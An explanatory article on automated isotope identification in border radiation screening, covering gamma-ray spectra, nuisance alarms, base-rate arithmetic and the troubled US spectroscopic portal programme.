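# Automated isotope identification in radiation screening at borders and in cities

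## How a radiation alarm is raised, identified and resolved

Automated isotope identification uses software to work out which radioactive substance an object contains from the radiation it gives off. An isotope is a particular form of an element. Caesium, for example, has a stable form, caesium-133, and a radioactive form, caesium-137, which instruments can recognise by the energy of its radiation. Border posts, seaports and airports in many countries, and some police forces, use radiation detectors, many of which have this software. Their officers are looking for nuclear material and for radioactive sources that have been stolen, lost or shipped without a licence.

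Most radiation alarms have innocent causes. Granite, ceramics and fertiliser are slightly radioactive, hospital patients can stay radioactive for days after a scan or treatment, and companies routinely ship radioactive material legally. Each of these alarms takes up an officer's time, and an officer who wrongly clears a dangerous load may never learn of the mistake. Software that identifies the isotope helps separate the harmless alarms from the others, and its errors matter because people act on what it reports.

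### The blueberries at Šalčininkai

Early on Tuesday 3 November 2026, a truck carrying 20 tonnes of blueberries from Belarus reached the Šalčininkai crossing on Lithuania's eastern border, where fixed monitoring equipment raised a radiation alarm. Officers of the State Border Guard Service rechecked the load with portable instruments and identified the isotope as caesium-137. Specialists at the Radiation Protection Centre recommended refusing the shipment, and the truck returned to Belarus with its cargo. The border guard service announced the refusal the next day, and the newsletter post *Lithuania Turns Back Radioactive Berries* (Teige, 2026) retells the announcement step by step.

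This can happen without any smuggling. Caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, has a half-life of about 30 years, so about two fifths of what the Chernobyl reactor released in 1986 remains. Much of that fallout landed on Belarus. Forest soils hold caesium near the surface, where plants and fungi take it up, and this is the most likely route into the berries. Lithuania's own food shows a weaker form of the same pattern. *Radiacinės saugos centro metinė ataskaita 2025*, the annual report of Lithuania's Radiation Protection Centre, records more caesium-137 in forest mushrooms and wild fish than in other foods, but notes that people eat too little of either for this to raise their exposure. The news site 15min reported, under the headline *Baltarusiškos voveraitės*, that border guards had also turned back seven tonnes of radioactive chanterelles from Belarus.

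### From the portal to the decision

The blueberry truck went through the usual sequence, which starts with a primary scan. A vehicle drives between two detector panels, which together make up a radiation portal monitor, while electronics count the gamma rays that reach the panels. Gamma rays are a very energetic form of light, and many radioactive isotopes emit them. If the count rises far enough above the normal level for that spot, the monitor raises an alarm. At this stage, the alarm depends on the monitor's settings and not on an officer's judgment. A truck that sets off no alarm drives on unless someone has another reason to stop it.

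After an alarm comes secondary inspection, a closer check of the one vehicle, parcel or person. Under the Lithuanian government's *Lithuania Orphan Ionizing Radiation Sources Resolution 94 2012* (2012), border guards who detect a radioactive cargo or vehicle first check the official documents travelling with it, which may be a permit to carry radioactive or nuclear material or a certificate of what the cargo contains. (An orphan source is a radioactive source outside anyone's control.) Checking the papers first makes sense because plenty of radioactive freight is legal. The Lithuanian border service, VSAT, logged 143 licensed radioactive consignments among its alarms in 2025, all of which passed through Vilnius airport on their way to medical use, according to its annual report, *2025 metų veiklos ataskaita* (2026).

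A load's papers can resolve an alarm only if radiation measurements are consistent with them, so officers also measure. They go over the load with portable instruments to find where the radiation comes from, then try to identify what is emitting it, typically with a handheld identifier, a portable detector that displays the name of the isotope its software has matched. Even before the isotope is identified, a reading that stays much the same along the whole trailer suggests that the goods themselves are radioactive, whereas a sharp rise at one point suggests a radioactive object among them.

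When the officer is unsure or the instrument's result is inconclusive, specialists take over part of the work. In Lithuania, this expert support comes from the Radiation Protection Centre, a regulator separate from the border service. The Centre has an accredited laboratory for measuring gamma-emitting isotopes and had 61 staff at the end of 2025, eleven of them with doctorates. During an international emergency exercise in Romania that year, its specialists and other Lithuanian laboratories analysed gamma-ray data supplied by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. People with that training can see why the software has handled a measurement badly, which a border guard with a queue of trucks waiting generally cannot do.

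Alarm resolution covers all the steps that lead to the final decision to release the cargo, hold it or refuse it entry. At Šalčininkai, the Centre assessed the radiation and recommended refusal, and the border service used its legal power to refuse entry. If the find is orphan nuclear material above an amount fixed in law, the Lithuanian government's resolution adds the safety requirements of a second regulator, the State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate. The identified isotope therefore helps determine which authorities deal with the cargo.

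Neighbouring Latvia divides the work differently. Border guards take the first measurement, and customs officers, food and veterinary inspectors, and port and airport employees also take part in the checks. The tax and customs authority, VID, covers these other groups in its training programme, *Radiācijas drošības apmācību programma personālam, kas iesaistīts radiometriskajā kontrolē uz valsts robežas* (2021). Few of these people are radiation specialists by profession, which is much of the reason for using software that suggests which isotope is present.

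On 28 January 2019, a portal alarm at the port of Rotterdam led to a container of scrap metal from Nigeria. The isotope was cobalt-60, which industry and hospitals use in strong sealed sources, and the radiation measured at the container was high enough that it had to be moved at once. Sending the load back, which is suitable for contaminated fruit, would have been a poor response here. The case comes from the IAEA's *Nálezy vysokoaktívnych zdrojov ionizujúceho žiarenia v kontajneroch obsahujúcich kovový šrot* (2019), a notice that Slovakia's transport ministry translated for its own use. The fruit and scrap metal alarms both started with a count that was too high, and it took a second measurement to distinguish fruit containing old fallout from an immediate danger to dock workers.

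### What a gamma-ray spectrum is

A nucleus that has just decayed often releases its leftover energy as gamma rays, whose energies are fixed for each isotope and measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Caesium-137 decays into a short-lived form of barium that emits 662 keV gamma rays, which textbooks list as the caesium line. Potassium-40, a natural isotope, has its line at 1,461 keV. It makes up about one in 8,500 potassium atoms and occurs wherever potassium does, including in soil, concrete, fertiliser and the human body.

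To measure these energies, an instrument detects gamma rays one at a time. Each ray gives up energy in a crystal, which produces a flash of light in proportion to that energy. (Some detectors use a semiconductor, which produces a pulse of electric charge instead.) The electronics measure the size of each flash and add one to the count for that energy. Over time the counts form a graph called the gamma-ray spectrum, with energy along the bottom and the number of rays up the side. The spectrum of a pure caesium-137 source has a clear peak at 662 keV.

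It also gives a good deal of clutter to the left of the hump, because many rays do not leave all their energy behind. A gamma ray can strike an electron, pass on part of its energy and escape from the detector with the rest. Physicists call this Compton scattering. The most that a ray of energy E can pass on in a single collision follows from the conservation of energy and momentum:

E_max = E × 2E / (511 + 2E)

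Energies in the formula are in keV, and 511 keV is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass. For the caesium line, the formula gives about 478 keV. A ray that scatters once in the detector and escapes adds a count between zero and 478 keV, and only rays that deposit all their energy add counts to the peak at 662 keV.

The panels of an ordinary border portal are slabs of plastic, which consists almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen. In such light atoms, gamma rays like those from caesium-137 and potassium-40 nearly always scatter and hardly ever deposit all their energy at once. Caesium-137 therefore produces a broad spread of counts below 478 keV and no useful peak at its full energy of 662 keV. Potassium-40 produces a similar spread up to about 1,240 keV, which overlaps the caesium counts. An operator can roughly separate lower energies from higher ones, but for the most part a plastic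 panel shows only that there is more radiation than usual.

A spectroscopic detector contains heavier atoms, such as the iodine in a sodium iodide crystal or the germanium in a semiconductor detector. These absorb a fair share of the rays completely, so the humps appear and the isotope becomes recognisable. Their sharpness depends on the material. A typical sodium iodide crystal spreads the caesium line over roughly 45 keV, while a good germanium detector confines it to about 2 keV but has to be kept very cold. Sharper lines are easier to tell apart, but germanium instruments are expensive and awkward to carry.

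Portals still use plastic detectors because large pieces of plastic are cheap. A truck spends only seconds between the panels, so catching enough gamma rays takes a large detector, and crystals of the same size would cost far more. Screening therefore has two stages. Large plastic panels check every vehicle quickly and crudely, and a small crystal is then used to check a few of them more slowly and in finer detail.

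### From the spectrum to a name

Identification software differs between manufacturers, who publish few details, but most of it works in roughly the same way. Suppose an officer holds an identifier against the side of a blueberry truck for a minute.

The instrument first records a spectrum of the truck. Potassium in the concrete, traces of uranium and thorium in the ground, and cosmic rays also add counts, and even at an empty crossing a spectrum shows the potassium line at 1,461 keV. The instrument therefore needs a spectrum of this background, recorded with no cargo nearby. If the background took five minutes to record and the truck took one, the software divides the background counts by five and subtracts them. The remaining counts should come from the load.

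The remainder always includes some random scatter, because radioactive decay is random. If one stretch of the spectrum collects 400 background counts on average, a given measurement will commonly differ from that by about 20, the square root of 400. An excess of 15 counts is within this scatter, but an excess of 300 is a real signal. Longer measurements make a signal easier to distinguish from scatter, because the signal grows in proportion to time and the scatter only with the square root of time.

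Next the software compares the remainder with a library, a stored list of isotopes and the spectra they produce. One approach is to search for humps and look up their energies. This is simple for caesium-137 and potassium-40, which have one prominent hump each. Many isotopes have several, which the software has to find at the right energies and in the right proportions. Another approach fits the whole spectrum as a mixture of library patterns, adjusting the amount of each isotope until the sum matches the measurement as closely as possible. Some newer systems replace the explicit comparison with a neural network trained on large numbers of example spectra.

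Each candidate then receives a score. Scoring methods vary, but a high score generally means that the expected pattern is present and that little of the spectrum remains unexplained. The screen shows the best match, perhaps a second one, and a confidence level, which may be a number or a high-to-low rating. It often also shows a category (natural, medical, industrial or nuclear).

The confidence figure describes how well the measurement fits an entry in the library, and it depends on the library containing the right entry. It does not estimate the chance that the truck carries something dangerous, which also depends on the very small share of trucks that carry anything dangerous.

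The category an instrument assigns can also mislead. Many instruments list caesium-137 as "industrial" because it is common in industrial measuring gauges and irradiation machines. For the blueberries, the isotope would be correct but the category misleading, since the caesium almost certainly came from fallout spread through the fruit, not from a gauge on board. Both sources produce the same line at 662 keV, so telling them apart takes information from outside the spectrum, such as how the radiation is spread along the trailer, what the goods are and which region they come from. Whether people may eat the berries depends on food law and on how much caesium there is, not just on which isotope it is, and the specialists at Šalčininkai answered that question.

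### False alarms, nuisance alarms, wrong names and missed sources

People in the field use "false alarm" loosely for any alarm that turns out to be a waste of time. The term covers two kinds of alarm that need different remedies.

Strictly, a false alarm is one that random variation causes when no source is present. Counts at an empty portal fluctuate all day, following the square-root rule described earlier, and occasionally rise high enough to trip the monitor. These alarms happen by chance, so a second measurement usually clears them. A nuisance alarm comes from real radiation with a harmless origin. Measuring again confirms it, so the officer has to work out what the source is before letting it go. Identifying the isotope helps the officer do this.

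The largest group of nuisance alarms comes from ordinary goods that contain natural radioactivity, known as naturally occurring radioactive material. Potash fertiliser contains potassium, which is naturally radioactive, and granite and the clays and minerals in ceramics contain traces of uranium and thorium. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), a report from the audit office of the US Congress on a fleet of almost 1,400 portals, lists ceramics, fertiliser and granite tile as commonly shipped cargo that sets off the portals, and notes the time customs officers spend dealing with these alarms. In Lithuania, a large share of the 82 radiological incidents that Radiacinės saugos centras registered and investigated in 2025 were cargoes stopped at border posts, including fire-resistant stone, ceramics, scrap metal and furniture.

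Patients are the second group. Doctors inject small amounts of short-lived isotopes to image organs, and give larger amounts of others, notably iodine-131, to treat thyroid disease. The most widely used imaging isotope, technetium-99m, loses half its activity every six hours and is soon gone. Iodine-131 takes eight days to lose half, and a patient can set off detectors for weeks after treatment. Patients also excrete some of it, and in 2025 the Centre's finds in Lithuania included municipal waste containing iodine-131.

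Industrial sources, the third group, are the hardest to treat as a category because whether they are harmless depends on their circumstances. A licensed density gauge travelling to a building site in its proper container causes a nuisance alarm, but the same gauge forgotten in a load of scrap is a danger to anyone who handles it. The spectrum may look much the same in both cases, so a source's licence and shipping papers can matter more than its spectrum.

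In 2025 VSAT's crossing points recorded 10,135 primary alarms, or about 28 a day, at a time when only 15 of the country's 35 crossing points were open. People who had undergone medical procedures with radioactive substances set off 274 of these alarms, and the licensed consignments at Vilnius airport set off 143. Officers let through nearly everything that set off an alarm. They refused entry to seven cargoes, about one for every 1,450 alarms. VSAT gives an explanation or outcome for only these 424 alarms, about 4 per cent of the total, and does not break down the other 9,711. Naturally radioactive goods probably caused many of those, and chance some.

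The blueberry alarm is hard to classify. The radiation was real, so the alarm was not false. A service interested only in terrorism might have filed it as a nuisance, because the cargo was neither a weapon nor a lost source. But the regulator wanted the berries kept out, and for a country that also uses its portals to keep contaminated food off the market, the alarm was correct. Whether an alarm counts as a nuisance depends on what the screening is for, so error rates from two countries are comparable only if both were looking for the same things.

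In an identification error, the alarm is real but the software reports an isotope that is not there or misses one that is. If it labels a harmless load as nuclear material, the truck waits, specialists have to examine the data and the exporter may lose a perishable cargo. If it labels a dangerous load as harmless, the officer may let it through. Expert support is meant to catch both errors, but only works if someone asks for it, and officers have less reason to query a familiar, reassuring name than an alarming one.

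The most serious error is to miss a source that officers should have stopped, and border statistics contain the least information about it. A source is missed either because no alarm sounds, which leaves nothing to count, or because someone wrongly clears the alarm. A wrongly cleared alarm looks the same in the log as the thousands that were resolved properly, so one raised by a cargo in Lithuania in 2025 would be among VSAT's 9,711. Authorities usually learn of a miss only if the source later turns up somewhere else. To estimate how often this happens, they have to run tests, sending known sources past the equipment and counting the failures.

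## The first border portals and the arithmetic of rare threats, 1990s to 2005

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left behind, by some estimates, about 30,000 nuclear weapons and more than 600 tonnes of material that could be used to make more. Several smuggling cases came to light in Germany and the Czech Republic in the early and middle 1990s, and the United States began helping former Soviet states secure the sites that held the material. Border detectors were the fallback in case thieves had already taken some, so the US Department of Energy named the border programme it set up in 1998 the Second Line of Defense.

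According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), six US agencies spent about $86 million between fiscal years 1992 and 2001 on helping some 30 countries stop nuclear smuggling. The money paid for boats, search tools and training as well as portals. By the end of that period, the Energy Department had installed 70 portals at eight sites in Russia, including a Moscow airport, and planned to equip close to 60 sites. Equipment that the State Department supplied to Lithuania, however, sat in the basement of the US embassy for about two years because the two sides disagreed about whether a $12,600 power line was needed.

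By the end of fiscal year 2005 the Second Line of Defense had equipped 83 sites in Russia, Greece and Lithuania at a cost of about $130 million, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006). The Greek work was part of the security effort before the 2004 Olympics. Across all US programmes, 36 countries had received detection equipment of some kind.

The agencies expected portals to deter smugglers as well as catch them. The Energy Department told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the programme's goals were to "deter, detect, and interdict" trafficking. GAO found in 2002 that recipient countries did not systematically report the nuclear material their officers detected, so the US agencies could not properly measure how well the equipment worked. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because there is no record of people who decided not to smuggle.

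### Portals at American ports of entry

US customs inspectors had carried pagers, small radiation detectors that clip to a belt, since 1998. The customs service turned to portals after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and began installing them in October 2002. That month, GAO (2002) testified to Congress that the country still lacked a comprehensive plan for radiation detection at all its border crossings and ports.

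The Department of Homeland Security took over the work in 2003 and wanted to screen every vehicle, container and person entering the country without delaying any of them. On an average day that meant about 64,000 containers, 365,000 vehicles and more than 1.1 million people. These figures come from GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006), an audit released on the same day and under the same main title as the one on foreign borders.

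The port director at San Ysidro, on the Mexican border in California, explained to the auditors why the two aims conflicted. Before radiation screening began, drivers there sometimes waited about two and a half hours. He estimated that an extra 20 seconds per vehicle could have lengthened the wait to three and a half or four hours. The delays add up because each driver also waits an extra 20 seconds for every car ahead, so his estimate implies a line of roughly 180 to 270 cars.

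By December 2005 the department had installed 670 of a planned 3,034 portals. Each cost between $49,000 and $60,000, and installation added about $200,000, since workers had to pour concrete, lay electrical lines and connect the alarms. To finish by September 2009 as planned, the department needed to install about 52 portals a month, but in 2005 it installed about 22 a month. GAO calculated that at that pace the department would finish around December 2014. Money reached the contractor late, and seaport operators feared that screening would delay their cargo.

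Customs decided where to install portals first by judging how vulnerable each type of entry point was. It made no formal threat assessment, so it had a precise target for the number of portals but no comparable estimate of the number of smugglers.

Several of the ports that GAO visited had 15 to 60 alarms a day, and the head of security at a large eastern seaport estimated about 150 at hers. Virtually all were nuisance alarms, but officers had to send every vehicle that set off an alarm to secondary inspection.

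GAO's auditors followed one such truck, which was carrying potassium hydroxide, a chemical that contains naturally radioactive potassium. An officer identified the source with a handheld identifier, had the driver open the back, looked at the cargo and let the truck go about 35 minutes after the first alarm. Officials described that time as typical of the site. At a busy land crossing the average was 20 minutes. If officers could not identify the material with the handheld device, they consulted the agency's scientists, which usually added 20 to 30 minutes and sometimes an hour or more.

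Homeland Security thought the audit gave the programme too little credit. In a letter printed with GAO's findings, it wrote that its portals had screened over 80 million vehicles and other conveyances and produced over 318,000 alarms, and that officers had resolved all of them, nearly all "in a matter of minutes". If each alarm had taken one officer 20 minutes, the total would be about 106,000 officer-hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. The true figure may be lower, since a car whose driver has just had a medical scan probably takes less time to search than a loaded truck.

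### Why almost every alarm is harmless

The base rate is the share of screened vehicles, parcels or people that carry a real threat. When it is very low, most alarms involve no real threat, even with an excellent detector.

In an example with invented numbers, a million vehicles pass through a portal and one of them carries a real threat. The portal has a 95 per cent chance of raising an alarm at that vehicle. It also raises a needless alarm, either a false alarm or a nuisance alarm, at 1 per cent of the others. The portal therefore raises about 10,000 needless alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones.

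The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(threat, given an alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, d is the chance that a real threat raises an alarm, and f is the chance that a harmless vehicle does. If p is one in a million, d is 0.95 and f is 0.01, the probability that an alarm is a real threat is about 0.000095, or one in roughly 10,500. The portal is still useful, because a vehicle that sets it off is 95 times as likely to be carrying a threat as one picked at random.

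Catching more threats would hardly change the chance that an alarm is real. If the portal caught every threat, about one alarm in 10,000 would be real, instead of one in 10,500. Cutting needless alarms to a tenth would raise the share to about one in 1,050. This is why portal operators care so much about granite and fertiliser, which set off such alarms.

The 1 per cent alarm rate in the example is on the high side. Homeland Security's totals work out to about four alarms per thousand conveyances, or about 4,000 per million, but the conclusion is the same at that rate.

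A shipment can be legitimate even when the software correctly identifies a worrying isotope. GAO learned of a truck at one seaport that set off both the primary and the secondary portal. The handheld identifier reported uranium-235, which can be used in weapons, along with uranium-238. Officers isolated the material, sent the readings to the agency's scientists, checked the driver and the companies in their databases, and telephoned the firm expecting the delivery. The firm said the pails on board held traces of uranium hexafluoride, which its laboratory was going to test. After an X-ray and a check of the transport rules, the officers let the truck go. Legal shipments of radioactive material are common. The IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place each year, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA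 occurred during transport* (2026).

### What software saves and what it risks

Identification software added to the hypothetical portal would examine each alarm and clear those it classified as harmless, so those vehicles could drive on without inspection. In this example, it would clear 90 per cent of needless alarms but also wrongly clear 2 per cent of alarms from real threats.

Needless alarms fall from 10,000 to 1,000, and detection falls from 95 per cent to 95 × 0.98, or 93.1 per cent. At 15 minutes per inspection, avoiding 9,000 alarms saves 2,250 officer-hours. The expected number of missed threats rises by 0.019 per million vehicles, or about one extra miss per 53 million vehicles.

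Whether this is a good bargain depends on how bad a miss is. Measure the harm of one miss in officer-hours and call it V. The software pays if the hours it saves are worth more than the extra misses it causes:

2,250 > 0.019 × V

It is therefore worthwhile only if V is below about 118,000 officer-hours, or about 66 years of one officer's work. At a hypothetical wage cost of $50 an hour, that is about $5.9 million.

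A miss could easily cost less than this. A scrapyard might find a lost industrial gauge that the border had let through and hand it in, with nobody hurt. But nuclear weapons can account for most of the expected harm even if they are a tiny fraction of the threats. Suppose that one missed threat in a thousand were a weapon and the other 999 did no harm. The software would then be worth using only if the expected harm from a missed weapon were below $5.9 billion. A nuclear explosion in a city would cost far more than that, but a smuggled weapon might never go off, and nobody has a good way of estimating the chance. People also reasonably disagree about what price to put on the deaths.

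The base rate matters just as much. The hours saved depend almost entirely on harmless traffic, which officers can count, while the extra misses are proportional to the number of real threats. If threats are ten times rarer, each miss must be valued ten times higher before the extra misses outweigh the hours saved. The table uses the same invented portal and software and changes only the base rate.

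| Invented base rate | Alarms for each real threat found | Extra misses per million vehicles | Software pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,050 | 0.19 | 11,800 officer-hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 10,500 | 0.019 | 118,000 officer-hours |
| 1 in 10 million | about 105,000 | 0.0019 | 1.18 million officer-hours |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1.05 million | 0.00019 | 11.8 million officer-hours |

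Two people can therefore agree on every measurable property of the software and still disagree about whether to install it. One may think smuggling is very rare and officers waste their time on alarms from ceramic tiles, while the other thinks smuggling happens occasionally and a single failure would be a catastrophe. Laboratory tests of the software cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about how often smuggling happens and how much harm a failure would do.

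The base rate also depends on what a border service is looking for. A service that stops contaminated food, as Lithuania's does, has a far higher base rate than one that looks only for weapon material.

### Queues, patients and habits

An inspection also takes up the truck driver's time. If the driver waits the same 15 minutes, and the driver's time is worth as much as the officer's, the software in the example saves 4,500 hours instead of 2,250, and the break-even value of a miss doubles to about 237,000. Port operators told GAO that nuisance alarms might become numerous enough to impede trade, although by early 2006 they had not greatly slowed it. The driver with the potassium hydroxide considered his delays minor.

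Delays at a seaport can also spread to cargo that set off no alarm, in which case the time of one officer and one driver is only part of the cost. Some port authorities feared losing tens of thousands of dollars in revenue if inspections disrupted their schedules. Such fears were one reason agreements with port operators took so long.

Some travellers set off radiation alarms because they have medical isotopes in their bodies. *The Response of Radiation Portal Monitors to Medical Radionuclides at Border Crossings* (2006) reports that about one American in 2,600 carries a detectable amount of a medical isotope, and that about 14.4 million medical procedures in the United States used such isotopes in 2001. If the 1.1 million people who entered the country each day had been typical of the population, more than 400 of them would have been carrying one. This is a rough upper estimate, since travellers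 are probably healthier than average, but at one land crossing GAO visited, medical isotopes in people caused most of the alarms.

Most of these patients lose a few minutes, but *Survey of Patient Release Information on Radiation and Security Checkpoints* refers to documented cases in which law enforcement officers questioned patients and even strip-searched them. Alarms also happen away from the border. Diagnostic Imaging describes a man who set off a detector in a tunnel while riding a bus from New York to Atlantic City. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that hospitals warn patients about alarms and give them documents to carry (Imaging Technology News, 2007). A document helps an honest patient, but officers still have to check that the isotope matches the patient's explanation.

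The effect on officers is harder to measure. In the invented example, an officer who resolves five alarms a shift and works 220 shifts a year would encounter a real threat about once in nine and a half years. By then the officer would have seen more than 10,000 harmless alarms and would reasonably expect another. Customs officials told GAO that nuisance alarms also had a benefit, because they gave officers valuable practice with the equipment. That practice teaches officers to use an identifier and follow the procedure, but it gives them much less experience of what a real threat looks like.

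This changes the calculation, which so far has assumed that officers never wrongly clear a threat. Suppose instead, again with invented percentages, that officers wrongly clear 5 per cent of the real threats when they face 10,000 needless alarms, and 3 per cent when they face only 1,000 and pay closer attention. Without the software, the portal and officer together stop 95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of threats. With it they stop 93.1 × 0.97, which is also about 90 per cent. The officers' better attention makes up for the software's mistakes, and the software still saves 2,250 hours. Defending the software on these grounds would require testing officers with and without it, which is a bigger job than testing the software alone.

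By the end of 2005, the US government was looking to software and new kinds of portals to reduce nuisance alarms, an effort that continued for the next two decades.

### How rare a real threat is

The best public evidence on the base rate comes from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), set up in 1995, which collects government reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA classes 359 of them, or nearly 8 per cent, as confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. It considers 3,147 unlikely to be connected with either, and has not determined the intent behind the other 1,120.

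The 359 incidents include scams, in which a seller passes off harmless material as radioactive. A portal should not alarm at such a load. Most confirmed trafficking is opportunistic and done for money, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), though the IAEA has received reports of a few better-organised cases in the past decade. The last large seizure of material that could be used in a weapon was in 1994. The governments concerned did not supply enough information for the IAEA to judge the 1,120 undetermined incidents. If all of them had been trafficking, the share would be 32 per cent instead of 8.

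Governments report voluntarily, and most report nothing in a given year. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents. The year before, 32 states had reported 147, of which three were likely trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents late, and it traces a rise in 2006 and 2007 to one state that changed its reporting practice. Changes in the yearly totals therefore partly reflect how diligently states report.

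Older totals are not comparable either. In 2006 GAO, citing the IAEA, reported 662 confirmed cases of illicit trafficking between 1993 and 2004. That is nearly twice the number the IAEA now places in its trafficking group for the whole period to 2025. If the early cases are all still in the database, at least 303 of them must now be in the other two groups. Since the database began, the IAEA has widened its scope from trafficking alone to all material outside official control. Comparing the two figures without knowing this could wrongly suggest that trafficking had fallen sharply.

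The IAEA also does not publish how many vehicles, parcels or people governments screened, so nobody can turn the 359 incidents into a base rate. National breakdowns are hard to find because only participating states have full access to the database and the public gets totals. *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (Pashby, 2026) reports eight cases of lost, stolen or otherwise uncontrolled material in ten years, based on figures the UK Home Office released to the journalist. That small count does not show how much material crossed the British border unnoticed.

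Not all the incidents occurred at borders. Police investigations uncovered several of the smuggling cases in a GAO list reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. More recently, Georgian authorities arrested a man on suspicion of trying to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Georgia arrests man for attempting sale of uranium-238 to foreign national*. Such cases are evidence of some sort of market, or at least of people hoping to sell. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded.

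Some commentators think the rarity is overstated. Walla (2026), in *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond*, points to two separate radiological incidents in Europe on a single day. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the threat is purely theoretical, but it does not establish whether the base rate is one in a million or one in a hundred million. That difference changes the value of the software in the table by a factor of a hundred.

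Homeland Security's totals from 2006 put a rough upper limit on how often screening finds a smuggled weapon or a stolen source. Suppose that none of the 318,000 alarms came from either, although the department did not quite say so in its letter. If something has not happened in a large number of independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below three divided by that number. For 80 million conveyances, that is fewer than one find in about 27 million. At that rate, the invented software would be worth having as long as a miss did less harm than the loss of about 3 million officer-hours. But the count leaves out missed sources, so the true base rate could be higher.

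## The spectroscopic portal programme and its cancellation, 2005 to 2011

The United States tried to reduce needless alarms by combining the portal and the handheld identifier in one instrument, the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal. It had spectroscopic detectors and identification software so that it could detect radiation and identify the source while a truck drove through. The software would label each load benign, suspect or a threat, and a benign load, such as ceramic tile, could continue without an inspection.

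Homeland Security's science directorate began the work in 2004. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, a new body in the same department, took it over the following year. Customs, a separate agency in the department, did not always want the same thing as the detection office, and its officers would have to use the portals.

According to a May 2009 GAO audit, the detection office expected spectroscopic portals to miss fewer threats and raise fewer innocent alarms. With a given detector, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, but detectors that record sharper spectra can in principle reduce both. The early evidence mostly supported the expectation of fewer innocent alarms. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared spectroscopic portals with the existing ones in July 2004, it found them better in some situations and equal in others. In a second small study a year later,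 they performed no better but raised fewer alarms at harmless material. The office went ahead, and in July 2006 it awarded Raytheon, Canberra and Thermo contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over five years.

### What the new portals would cost

GAO told Congress in March 2007 that a new portal cost six times as much as an existing one. The ratio is smaller when estimates include installation and upkeep, because these are expensive for both kinds. In 2008 GAO estimated lifetime costs of about $822,000 for a new cargo portal and $308,000 for an old one, and it repeated those figures to Congress in 2009. The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011), a review that Congress ordered, used the office's own later figures of about $1.2 million for a new portal and $600,000 for an old one over ten years.

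The estimated cost of the whole portal programme, old and new equipment together, rose from $399 million in 2003 to $2.1 billion in 2008, according to Physics Today's *Price overruns for nuke detectors likely to be in the billions* (2008). GAO thought even the higher figure was too low, partly because GAO counted upkeep and the detection office did not. The office replied that running costs did not belong in its budget, as Government Executive's *DHS radiation detection program may exceed cost estimates by $1 billion* (2008) reported. Even if that was correct, the money had to come from another budget. A customs official named Owen, quoted by the trade reporter Biesecker, worried that the cost would "fall on the backs of the operator".

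At the invented wage of $50 an hour from the earlier example, an extra $600,000 per portal would pay for 12,000 officer-hours, or about 3.3 hours a day for ten years. If each avoided inspection saves an officer 20 minutes, a new portal would have to prevent about ten inspections a day to cover its extra cost. Several of the ports GAO had visited earlier had only 15 to 60 alarms a day in total. The committee also concluded that the new portals cost more even after counting the time they saved, so only better security could justify buying them.

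The office's first cost-benefit analysis, in 2006, focused on time savings. The auditors objected that it used assumed performance instead of test results and did not estimate how often the new portals would miss or misidentify dangerous material (GAO summarised the objection for Congress in September 2007). Without that estimate, nobody could do a break-even calculation weighing hours saved against extra misses.

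### "A significant increase in operational effectiveness"

In the department's budget law of October 2006, Congress barred full-scale purchase of the portals until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that they would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". Congress repeated the condition in later budgets.

The condition sensibly judged the portals by comparison rather than in isolation. But it did not specify how large an increase counted as significant, or whether fewer inspections could make up for a small gain in detection. It also left out price, so a portal could pass and still be a bad purchase. The Secretary who had to certify the portals also ran the department that wanted to buy them.

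Customs, the detection office and the department's management did not agree on criteria for the new portals until July 2008, more than a year after the tests the office had first meant to rely on. In primary scanning, the portals had to detect nuclear material and medical and industrial sources at least as well as the existing equipment, and do better in one class of cases. They also had to send at least 80 per cent fewer trucks to secondary inspection when the only radiation came from natural material. In secondary inspection, they had to be at most half as likely as the handheld identifiers to misidentify nuclear material as something else, and they had to shorten the average time for releasing a truck.

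GAO judged that this standard required only a marginal improvement in finding certain nuclear materials during the primary scan and a large cut in innocent alarms. A portal could therefore have met much of the standard by saving work. That would have been a respectable reason to buy it, but in its draft cost-benefit analysis the office recommended the purchase on the grounds that it would reduce the threat of a nuclear attack.

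The criteria also set the required improvement relative to the plastic portals as they were, although the detection office had not finished tuning their software. Its officials expected only small gains from the tuning, but if the required improvement was also small, tuning might have provided some of it for much less money. GAO recommended comparing the new portals with the full potential of the old ones, and the department disagreed.

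### The Nevada tests of 2007

The office tested the portals at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007. It wanted the Secretary's certification by 26 June and 225 portals in place by the end of 2008. In May, the chairs of both congressional homeland security committees asked GAO to check that any purchase would be based on "realistic performance testing in operational environments", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Homeland Security Committee Chairs Question DHS Detector Plan* (2007).

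GAO told Congress in September that the tests were biased. Before the formal runs, the office had held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals" in which the manufacturers collected data and adjusted their systems. The manufacturers had therefore already practised on almost all the materials used in the formal tests, and on most combinations of them.

A manufacturer that has recorded the spectrum of a particular source in a particular load can adjust its software until the software identifies that spectrum correctly. A second test on the same source cannot show whether the change also helps with new sources. Developers need practice material, but a fair test uses items they have not seen.

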